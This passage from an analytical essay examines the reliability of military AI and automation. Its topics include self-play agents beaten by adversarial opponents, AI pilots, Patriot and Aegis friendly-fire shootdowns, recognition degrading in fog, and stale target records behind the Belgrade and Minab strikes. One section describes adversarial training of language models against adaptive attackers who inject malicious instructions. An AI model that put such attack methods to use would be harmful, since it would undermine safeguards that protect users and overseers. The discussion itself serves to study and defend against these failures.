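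*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) used several training recipes to produce agents for a card game with chance and hidden cards. It entered 20 of the agents in a playoff and also tested the recipes against four outsiders: a random player, a hand-written program and two language models. One recipe did best against all four outsiders but finished near the bottom of the playoff. Late in training, its agents had played nearly 60 per cent of their games against fixed opponents with very different styles, about twice the share in a rival recipe. That may explain the result, but such figures were available for only some of the recipes. On this evidence, an air force that chose its software through an internal tournament could pick a program that does worse against unfamiliar opponents, though the evidence comes from one card game.

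An enemy can also take options away. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary blocked selected moves of agents that had learned by self-play, mostly in simplified poker. Among the poker games, the weakness grew with the size of the game. Targeted blocking was 2.2 times as effective as random blocking in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. More training did not help the agents recover. The military equivalent would be an enemy closing a drone's usual approach route, though these games are tiny compared with any battle.

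### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held one of the few contests in which machines from rival teams have competed against each other without human help. *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (DARPA, 2016) calls the Las Vegas event the first all-hacking tournament. Seven computers searched unfamiliar programs for security flaws, repaired their own copies and attacked those of the other six. An air gap prevented the teams from intervening. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) explains that, over more than 95 rounds, the organisers also gave each machine's repairs to its rivals, which could copy them or look for weaknesses in them.

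Brumley's company, ForAllSecure, built Mayhem, which won the contest. Its team described the experience in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, an episode of the company's own podcast hosted by Vamosi. Installing a repair took a program offline for a round, so the system defending it lost points. When Mayhem could crash a rival's program but not take control of it, it sent the crash anyway, because the team hoped the rival would waste a round on a repair.

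After a strong start, Mayhem stopped sending anything. Its team could see it was still drawing plenty of power, so it looked busy from outside. They asked for a reboot, but DARPA's staff checked their own equipment, found no fault and refused. Mike Walker, who ran the contest, said Mayhem "had simply stopped playing the game", and full autonomy meant the organisers could not intervene.

Mayhem still won. It had built up a large lead, and an idle machine could still score well because many of the programs never came under successful attack and needed no repair. TechBeacon reported that it later recovered "seemingly from nowhere". The team never established what had gone wrong, though one theory was a failing disk. Some officials apparently noticed Mayhem sending answers for rounds that had already ended, which suggests a growing backlog. One team member thought the problem appeared only after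 a certain time, since no rehearsal had run that long.

If that is right, the length of the contest alone caused a distribution shift, without any clever move by a rival. The failure closely resembles Clausewitz's example of the traveller who finds no fresh horses. The consequences would be more serious for an air-defence battery that went silent for hours than they were under the contest's scoring.

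### AI pilots, from simulators to real aircraft

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials of August 2020, AI pilots flew simulated F-16s. On the second day the teams' AI pilots fought one another, with 20 set-ups per match. The strongest, Heron Systems' Falco, pursued every possible shot and charged opponents head-on, sometimes winning in a single pass, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020). Falco later beat a human F-16 instructor.

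A fighter pilot who co-hosted the event called Falco's aim "superhuman". According to Aviation Today (2020), he also cautioned that the program had exact data on the state of both aircraft, which is never available in real combat. The head-on charges may also be partly due to the simulator, where a program that collides loses only one match. Two real aircraft running software that attacks this way could easily fly into each other.

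AI pilots have since flown real aircraft. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) dates the first in-air dogfight between a human and an AI to 2023. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes an AI-controlled F-16 that carried the secretary as it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour.

In Sweden, Saab put Centaur, an AI pilot made by the German company Helsing, into a Gripen E fighter. Centaur had trained against itself in a simulator, according to The Defense Post. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that it faced a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range on 3 June 2025. The testers varied the starting distances and speeds and cut off the data from command and control, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025). These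 changes were a sensible check on whether self-play had left Centaur brittle, although the testers chose them all themselves.

The American trials of 2026 addressed the problem of perfect information, which had made Falco look better than it was. In April an AI used live data from an infrared sensor to fly the X-62, a modified F-16, through 27 interceptions in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38 jet (AVweb, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). In July DARPA (2026) announced that an AI had flown a standard F-16 with a pilot aboard who could take over by flipping a switch. That month *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that an uncrewed fighter had launched a real air-to-air missile.

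AI now routinely flies mock dogfights at close range, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* names combat beyond visual range as the next step. James Valpiani, the outgoing manager of DARPA's programme, said many hard questions remain about how far anyone can trust combat AI in "the extreme fog and friction of modern warfare".

His caution seems right. The flights show that AI can handle a real aircraft and real sensors, which was far from obvious in 2020. They show much less about how it would fare against unfamiliar opponents, because the other aircraft in these tests belonged to the testers' own side. Falco and its rivals came from competing teams, but those teams had all prepared for the same simulator and rules.

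### Why more testing cannot close the gap

Because the enemy's weapon is secret, engineers have to test their own against a stand-in. They can base it partly on intelligence reports and wreckage, but they have to guess the rest, and their guesses are likely to resemble the opponents their weapon was already trained to face.

The enemy's software also changes, so a test result from March may no longer apply in April. Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers normally validate a safety-critical system and then freeze it, so that later training cannot introduce new faults. Freezing the system also gives an enemy a fixed target to study, but if it keeps learning, it soon differs from the version that passed the tests.

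Peacetime observation is also flawed because both sides know they are being watched. Armed forces keep some radar and weapon settings for war, known as wartime reserve modes, because these work best against an enemy who has never seen them. A state may also fly its drones cautiously near a border for years and remove the restrictions on the first day of fighting, so recording more peacetime flights would not show how the drones will behave in war.

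Secrecy protects a learning system as well as endangering it, because an enemy gets less practice against a system it can't access. The attack on the simulated runner took 20 million steps of practice against that runner, and no enemy will get anything like this from real battles. In a long war, though, a brigade can search for an adversarial policy more slowly by hand, launching drones every day, dropping the tactics that fail and repeating those that work.

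It is also unclear how a weapon would behave against an unfamiliar opponent. The runner fell over and KataGo lost its stones, and neither failure would hurt a bystander or provoke a government. None of these experiments measured whether an unfamiliar opponent makes a system more violent. In the toy model, such an opponent could make a system's reply larger or smaller, and the engineers would not know which beforehand. This is a reason to distrust any estimate of the feedback gain between two secret systems, whether it is above or below 1.

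### What can narrow it

Adversarial training, in which a system practises against opponents built to defeat it, is the most direct remedy. Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any one fixed attack took little computing. The bottleneck was finding new attacks to train on, which took 18 times as much computing as the defence. They thought a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

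Work on language models gives this hope some support. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained models to resist malicious instructions in their input while the attacking model kept adapting to them. Their resistance rose fairly steadily on tests outside the training set, and they ended up more resistant than models trained against frozen attackers. But the last KataGo defender had also beaten every earlier attacker, and its weakness appeared only when somebody trained a new attacker.

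Training against varied opponents also helps. *DiffFP* describes driving software that trained against an ensemble of different adversaries, and the card-game result supports this too. An army could also let several separately built systems vote on each decision, but this works only if they have different weaknesses. Several Go programs from different makers lost to the same ring attack, so a committee of them might have agreed on the losing move. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many systems fail in the same way because they share a design, software or data.

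Simple fixed rules give the firmest guarantees, but only over a narrow area. The rule against early passing ended KataGo's first problem and left it about as strong as before, but did not fix its problem with rings. A weapon's software could also contain a boundary that it may not cross, whatever the opponent does. A second X-62 programme in April 2026 evaluated safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator, according to AVweb. Such rules can limit where an aircraft fights, even though they cannot make it fight well against an unfamiliar opponent.

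The blind runner showed that simplicity has drawbacks in combat. Because it ignored its opponent, it almost never lost to the blocker on the floor, but it lost to a blocker that stood up and blocked much more often than a sighted runner did.

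## Misidentified targets and recognition that worsens in the field

In the games and simulations, each program's opponent was already identified. An air-defence system has to identify its targets first, and it can label a harmless object hostile (a false alarm) or a hostile one harmless (a miss). Lowering the threshold for treating a radar track as hostile catches more attackers but also misidentifies more friendly aircraft. Only better sensors or better software can reduce both errors at once.

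The value of an alarm also depends on the base rate, the share of tracks that really are hostile. Suppose a system follows 100,000 tracks, of which 1 in 1,000 is hostile, and flags 99 per cent of the hostile tracks and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 99 of the 100 hostile tracks but also 999 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of its 1,098 alarms are correct. The table shows three other invented settings for the same traffic.

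| Threshold | Attackers caught, of 100 | Harmless objects flagged, of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | almost 100 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Low (the example above) | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| High | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Very high | 60 | 10 | 86% |

During a mass raid, the base rate rises. If 1 track in 10 is hostile, the system in the example catches 9,900 attackers and flags 900 harmless objects, so 92 per cent of its alarms are correct, although the system itself has not changed. A crew that learned to trust its alarms in a raid would be wrong to trust them as much in a quiet week.

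It can make sense to fire at something that is probably harmless. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 20 people on average, and a mistaken shot kills an aircrew of two. Then firing kills fewer people on average than holding fire whenever the chance that the target is hostile exceeds 2 in 22, or about 9 per cent. An army that set its threshold this way could shoot down as many as ten harmless aircraft for every attacker. If the harmless aircraft might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, like the one the Vincennes shot down, the chance would have to exceed about 94 per cent. Whoever sets an autonomous weapon's threshold must do so before launch, by guessing what will be flying.

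### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system operated among far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. None of the nine missiles did any damage, but Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

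Two losses in 41,000 flights is a low rate, about 1 in 20,000, but they made up 18 per cent of the American batteries' 11 engagements. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, called that share unacceptable in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). With so few enemy missiles, keeping the share down to 1 per cent would have required Patriots to make fewer than one such error in about 450,000 flights.

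The first aircraft was a British Tornado, ZG710, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003 after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was heading straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification request and received no reply. The crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died instantly.

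The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew had obeyed their rules of engagement. The misidentification began with the criteria the Patriot's computer used to classify hostile missiles, which were based partly on flight profile. Its programmers had made them broad enough to cover the many kinds of anti-radiation missile on sale around the world, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

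The Tornado's failure to identify itself had a separate cause. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which replies to a coded radio signal. The Tornado's system had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the system before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, which the battery had not loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

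When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, a target's failure to answer an IFF query is weak evidence that it is hostile. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, if 1 per cent of the aircraft had a faulty IFF, 40 of them would fail to answer for every missile. The real fault rate is not public, but the Defense Science Board judged that the encrypted IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises.

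The crew had little time, but more than accounts of machine warfare tend to suggest. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the misclassification and the Tornado's destruction. The inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but they had been trained to engage early and trust the system.

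After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before anything fired. This precaution led to the second loss, on 2 April, which Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

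Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longstanding critic of the Patriot, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that nearby batteries had picked up one another's signals. Scharre reports that army investigators remained unsure why the interceptors then homed in on the fighter. Hawley's earlier study describes the F/A-18 itself as misclassified, so the public accounts do not quite agree on whether the computer mislabelled a real object or tracked one that did not exist.

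Between these two shootdowns, on 25 March, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, and the F-16 fired at the radar (FlightGlobal (2004)). The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. Nobody died, but the incident resembled half of an exchange in the toy model, because one friendly system's mistake led to a mistake by the other.

These failures show what happens when an army uses an automatic system in conditions its designers did not have in mind. They were not failures of machine learning, because the software followed rules that people had written. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the Patriot's automatic mode had inherited its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little at that height is friendly, but in 2003 the Patriot was operating over Kuwait, where nearly everything in the air was.

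### Checks that fail together

A second check can make a false alarm much less dangerous, depending on how much it repeats the first system's mistakes. Suppose another system with the same error rates examines each of the 1,098 alarms from the first example. If the two systems make their mistakes independently, the second confirms 98 of the 99 attackers and only 10 of the 999 harmless objects, so 91 per cent of the confirmed alarms are correct. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 9 per cent.

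The three safeguards that failed at once in the Tornado case (the automatic classification, the IFF and the human operator) seem less independent than Scharre says. The Patriot treated the lack of an IFF reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so a dead transponder defeated the IFF check and also contributed to the misclassification. The operators then judged the track from a display that showed the result of both. They had no link to a wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought such a link would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

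This is a common-mode failure on the scale of one battery. Every battery with the same classification criteria would have been liable to mistake the same Tornado for a missile. Scharre considers this shared vulnerability the main difference between autonomous weapons and armed people. People who face the same situation reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once, whereas a fleet of identical weapons might.

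Variation among human operators offers only limited protection, though, because armies work hard to reduce it. Hawley reports that Army investigators found the Patriot community had drilled its crews to follow routines and trust the system without question. Another crew with the same training might well have fired at the Tornado too. The Defense Science Board sensibly recommended giving operators more control, but an operator adds little if all his information comes from the machine he is supposed to check.

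### Normal accidents, and the case of Aegis

In *Normal Accidents*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce disasters however hard people try to prevent them, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts that seem unrelated can affect each other in unforeseen ways, and tight coupling means that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two water pumps. The backup cooling could not work because somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The first steps of the accident took 13 seconds, and the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve.

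Scharre reads the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents. The F/A-18 case fits that reading well, because interference, standby launchers and an ambiguous order combined in a way that nobody seems to have expected, and one of the three was a safety measure. The British defence minister, announcing the Tornado findings to Parliament, also said that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin (2004)).

High-reliability theorists take the opposite view. The first of them, a group of researchers at Berkeley, studied air traffic control, electricity supply and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. They found organisations that ran dangerous technology with far fewer disasters than Perrow's argument would suggest. Such organisations train constantly, treat small faults as warnings, and expect junior staff to speak up. On this view, neglect caused the Patriot deaths. The evidence for that is strong.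 Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot misclassified aircraft, but its developers did not fully fix the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. Hawley had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode.

Aegis, the combat system of the Vincennes, is the usual military counterexample to Perrow. In *Army of None*, Scharre compares Aegis crews favourably with the Patriot units of 2003. Like Patriot, Aegis can fire automatically, but its crews decide in advance which kinds of target qualify, rehearse those settings, and see supervising the machine as their job. After 1988, Aegis seemed to show that an organisation could learn to handle dangerous automation.

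On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at another. Both jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after fighting the Houthis, the Iran-backed group in Yemen. The cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The jet's two aviators watched the ship's missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

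Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the evening from the Navy's investigation. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. People aboard believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody tagged the two jets "unknown". The cruiser fired at 11.25 and 11.26 p.m., and its crew targeted a third jet without firing. Although someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

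Other sensors that might have caught the mistake were also impaired. TWZ reports that the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and that the radar plane overhead had problems. The crew on duty did not know their IFF was not working.

The investigators blamed people first. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they judged the captain's decision to fire not "prudent" on the information he had. The Navy removed him from command. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists failings that high-reliability theorists would recognise: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that colleagues did not challenge the captain firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of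 the previous 45 days with the strike group.

The IFF problem fits Perrow's argument better. A naval officer told reporters that it came partly from software and affected ships across the fleet, so many crews had a fault that could make friendly contacts appear as unknown. Good training on one ship helps less against a common-mode failure that its crew has never heard of. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

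Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow's gives no accident rate, so a long period without accidents does not count against it, and defenders of the other theory can say after any disaster that the organisation had stopped being reliable. The two shootdowns do suggest that reliability can be lost. The Navy had decades of experience with Aegis, but it sent a poorly integrated ship into its first major fight with that strike group, and the safeguards failed within days.

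Perrow's argument is stronger for autonomous weapons. The habits that make an organisation reliable consist largely of people noticing something odd during an operation and stopping to ask about it. Nobody can do this once a weapon has flown out of contact, so the organisation has to take all its care before launch, when the combination of faults that will matter has not yet occurred.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

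Soon after the war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, a missed threat and a false alarm occurred less than a day apart. On the morning of 1 March, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six soldiers. An anonymous official in ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026) identified it as a jet-powered Shahed. An alarm had sent the soldiers into bunkers, but about 20 minutes before the strike they were told it was safe to go back to work.

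The army's inquiry found that neither radar nor any other defence detected the drone and that no alarm sounded before it hit (Times Republican's *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026)). The defences failed at sensing, the first step of the engagement cycle, and no threshold could have helped because the drone never became a track. The inquiry also concluded that the army had made every effort to protect the soldiers, but the soldiers' sworn statements contradict this. Several had asked for a system to stop drones, and one recalled hearing that it was "not a priority" for the port, according to AsiaOne's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026). The nearest Patriot was more than 16 kilometres away and poorly suited to shooting down drones.

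At about 7 a.m. the next day, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, attributes the shootdowns to Kuwaiti air defences during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The cause was under investigation when the statement was issued.

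The more specific accounts are unofficial. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet, but did not know whether the American aircraft had their IFF on. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. The Wall Street Journal's sources said a single F/A-18 was responsible, but nobody had corroborated this by June, when Iranian pilots said on state television that their low-level bombing raid had caused the confusion (Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). The pilots had an obvious interest in taking the credit.

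No inquiry has shown that the drone attack on the port affected whoever fired at the F-15Es. It may have, because defenders who have just seen an undetected drone kill six people have a reason to fire sooner at the next unidentified object, which amounts to lowering the threshold. The magazine notes that Kuwaiti forces were on edge, but the air raid under way that morning would have been enough to explain that.

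The latest case is from 4 December 2026, when the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. In a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after several Iranian drone and missile threats (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 before the pilot ejected. Iran gave conflicting accounts, one of which also blamed a second American F-16 (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The full investigation is still open.

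None of the published findings on these incidents names an AI system as a cause. On the Gettysburg, a captain decided to fire while working with faulty equipment, and the port's defences did not detect the drone. The public does not know why friendly aircraft were mistaken for enemies in the F-15E and F-16 incidents. A machine might have done better, because software that compared camera images with a library of aircraft could plausibly have recognised an F-15E, and fear caused by the previous day's news would not have affected the result.

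All three shootdowns came during or soon after an attack by drones or missiles, when defenders expect more of them and have less time to check. These conditions would be as difficult for a machine as for a crew. The aircraft that the Gettysburg fired on were also flying towards the ships that the Houthis had been attacking, just as the Tornado had looked most like a missile when it descended towards its base. Cheap drones make this worse because one side can send them often, and every wave puts defenders on alert while friendly aircraft are taking off and coming home.

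### How recognition degrades in use

A recognition system can also get worse after it has passed its tests, even if nobody changes the code. This is called algorithmic degradation, and most of its causes are kinds of distribution shift.

Weather is the best-measured cause of worse recognition in the field. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues tested standard object detectors on images with artificial snow, fog, blur and noise in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019). The detectors fell to between 30 and 60 per cent of their normal performance. Adding images with altered textures to the training set recovered a good part of the loss. These detectors are old and the snow was synthetic, so we can infer little from the exact figures about a drone built in 2026, but the results show that a detector's score on clear images is a poor guide to its performance in fog.

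A change of viewpoint can reduce accuracy more. In 2021 Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force program that had learned to recognise missiles using data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. On data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, although it estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called it "confidently wrong". This is one informal account of one experiment, but KataGo showed the same combination of falling accuracy and steady confidence when it was about to lose its ring of stones.

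An enemy can also paint its vehicles, cover them with nets and branches, weld cages onto them or buy a new model, and the software then has to recognise something that was not in its training images. Decoys are a further problem. The British inquiry proposed that the Patriot's criteria fit only the missiles Iraq was known to own. Such criteria would probably have spared the Tornado, but they would also have been more likely to miss a missile that Iraq had acquired in secret.

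Sensors also wear out. Dust scratches a lens, vibration shifts a camera and a transponder loses power. The Gettysburg and Tornado cases show how hard such faults are to notice from inside, because a broken IFF looks the same as an aircraft that does not respond. A person may remember that the equipment has been unreliable all week. Software accounts for this only if someone has built in a way to measure the sensor's condition. The Tornado's warning light did not cover every kind of failure.

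A small attack drone cannot carry the hardware used to train large models, so engineers shrink the model by removing connections, which is called pruning, or by storing its numbers less precisely. Hooker and colleagues, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), found that heavily pruned image classifiers kept nearly the same overall accuracy but did much worse on a small group of images, often unusual or difficult ones. A compressed model could therefore score well on average across thousands of ordinary tanks and still do poorly on unusual vehicles that are harder to recognize.

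Small computers also tend to process low-resolution images. At a distance of one kilometre, a camera with a 40-degree field of view captures an area about 730 metres wide. If the software reduces the image to 640 pixels across, a Shahed with a wingspan of 2.5 metres spans about two pixels. At 1,920 pixels across, it would span between six and seven, which is still very few for telling a drone from a large bird.

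Even moderate degradation has a large effect when attackers are rare. Suppose fog reduces the share of attackers that the system in the first example catches from 99 to 60 per cent, and raises its false alarms from 1 to 3 per cent of harmless tracks. The system now flags 60 attackers and 2,997 harmless objects out of 100,000 tracks. The crew gets almost three times as many alarms, about 2 per cent of them correct, and 40 attackers go unflagged. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. The degradation is also hard to detect in the field, because nobody labels the objects in a battle and a destroyed target often leaves too little to identify.

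When a weapon loses its communications link, its orders go out of date even though it still recognises targets correctly. How long it can keep acting on those orders depends on the weapon. Scharre compares two that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that its operator has chosen. The Israeli Harpy searches for radars by itself and can stay up for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may have no way to call it back. A Harpy launched ten minutes before a ceasefire could correctly identify a radar and destroy it two hours after the ceasefire began. Engineers can program a weapon to turn back or destroy itself when it loses contact, but an enemy who learns of this rule could defeat the weapon by jamming its link.

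## Corrupted, outdated and invented information

A weapon's orders can also be wrong before launch because whoever wrote them relied on a false record. The record may describe a building as it was seven years ago, a chatbot may have made it up, or an enemy may have corrupted it. In all these cases, the weapon can follow its orders exactly and still hit the wrong target.

### How doubts disappear between the source and the strike

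Suppose an analyst studies a satellite photograph of a building on a coast and concludes, with about 80 per cent confidence, that it is a naval barracks. She enters it in a database that has fields for the building's type and coordinates, but none for her confidence. Years later, another analyst uses targeting software to search the database for naval facilities. The search returns thousands of buildings, and the entry for this one looks the same as those for buildings confirmed last week. The commander then gets a list that gives each target's name, priority and suggested weapon, and the crew programming the missile gets only the coordinates.

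Each step drops information for a sensible reason. People can only search a database if its entries are uniform, a commander with a thousand targets cannot read a thousand files, and the missile needs only a location. But coordinates can be accurate to within a few metres and still belong to the wrong building, and people easily mistake this precision for certainty about the target.

Records also become less reliable as they age. If one building in a hundred changes its use each year, about 68 records in a list of 1,000 targets will be wrong after seven years without updates.

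### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to nominate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told a committee of the House of Representatives that July that an officer had the headquarters' street address but not its coordinates, so he estimated its position from the numbering of nearby streets and picked the embassy by mistake. Soldiers use this kind of technique to find their way on land, and it gives only an approximate location.

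The armed forces kept lists of places not to bomb, and embassies were on them. But China had moved its embassy across the city in 1996. Although American diplomats had visited the new embassy, none of the databases used to check targets had its location, so reviewers found no conflict. Tenet called the process circular because it checked the target only against records that had the same gap. One intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues before the raid, but the raid went ahead.

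China has never accepted this explanation. In October 1999 the Observer, a British newspaper, reported that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately, but American and British ministers denied it. If Tenet's account is right, the bombs worked as intended and the bomber's crew made no mistakes.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The military had believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the death toll at 175 or more, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put it at 165 or more.

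The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that a US analyst flagged changes to the site in 2019, using a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New York Times found that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old.

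Three other officials told CNN that people preparing the strikes had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though their target-development software displayed alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* summarises their account.

Both accounts can be true, but they call for different remedies. The 2019 note was lost between two computer systems, and linking them might have prevented this. A better database would not have helped with the alerts about old intelligence, because they reached the people building the target list, who apparently set them aside.

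In a further check called target vetting, which is optional under American doctrine, analysts test the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target.

### The dispute over Maven

The US military's Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers find targets. Anthropic's language model Claude was running inside it. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time, an average of about one every minute and a half.

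Accounts conflict even on what the AI did. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote in March that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which looked more like a common human one.

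By September the explanation had shifted. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, cited in a Bloomberg investigation, listed over-reliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation, but its headline claims much more than the officials did. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported.

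The outdated record is enough to explain the strike without any AI, since much the same thing happened in Belgrade with paper maps and street numbers. AI could still have contributed by speeding up the work so much that nobody stopped to look at a seven-year-old photograph. Investigators would have to publish what Maven displayed about this site, and how long anyone spent looking at it, to settle the matter.

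A general from outside CENTCOM led the inquiry into the Iran school strike, and CENTCOM received the findings in April. Members of Congress demanded their release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

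The delay may have done practical harm. CNN's sources said CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry learned from its interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. By early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. One US official defended this, saying the inquiry was meant to replace that review and CENTCOM needed more time because some of the failures went back years.

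### A cargo that a chatbot made up

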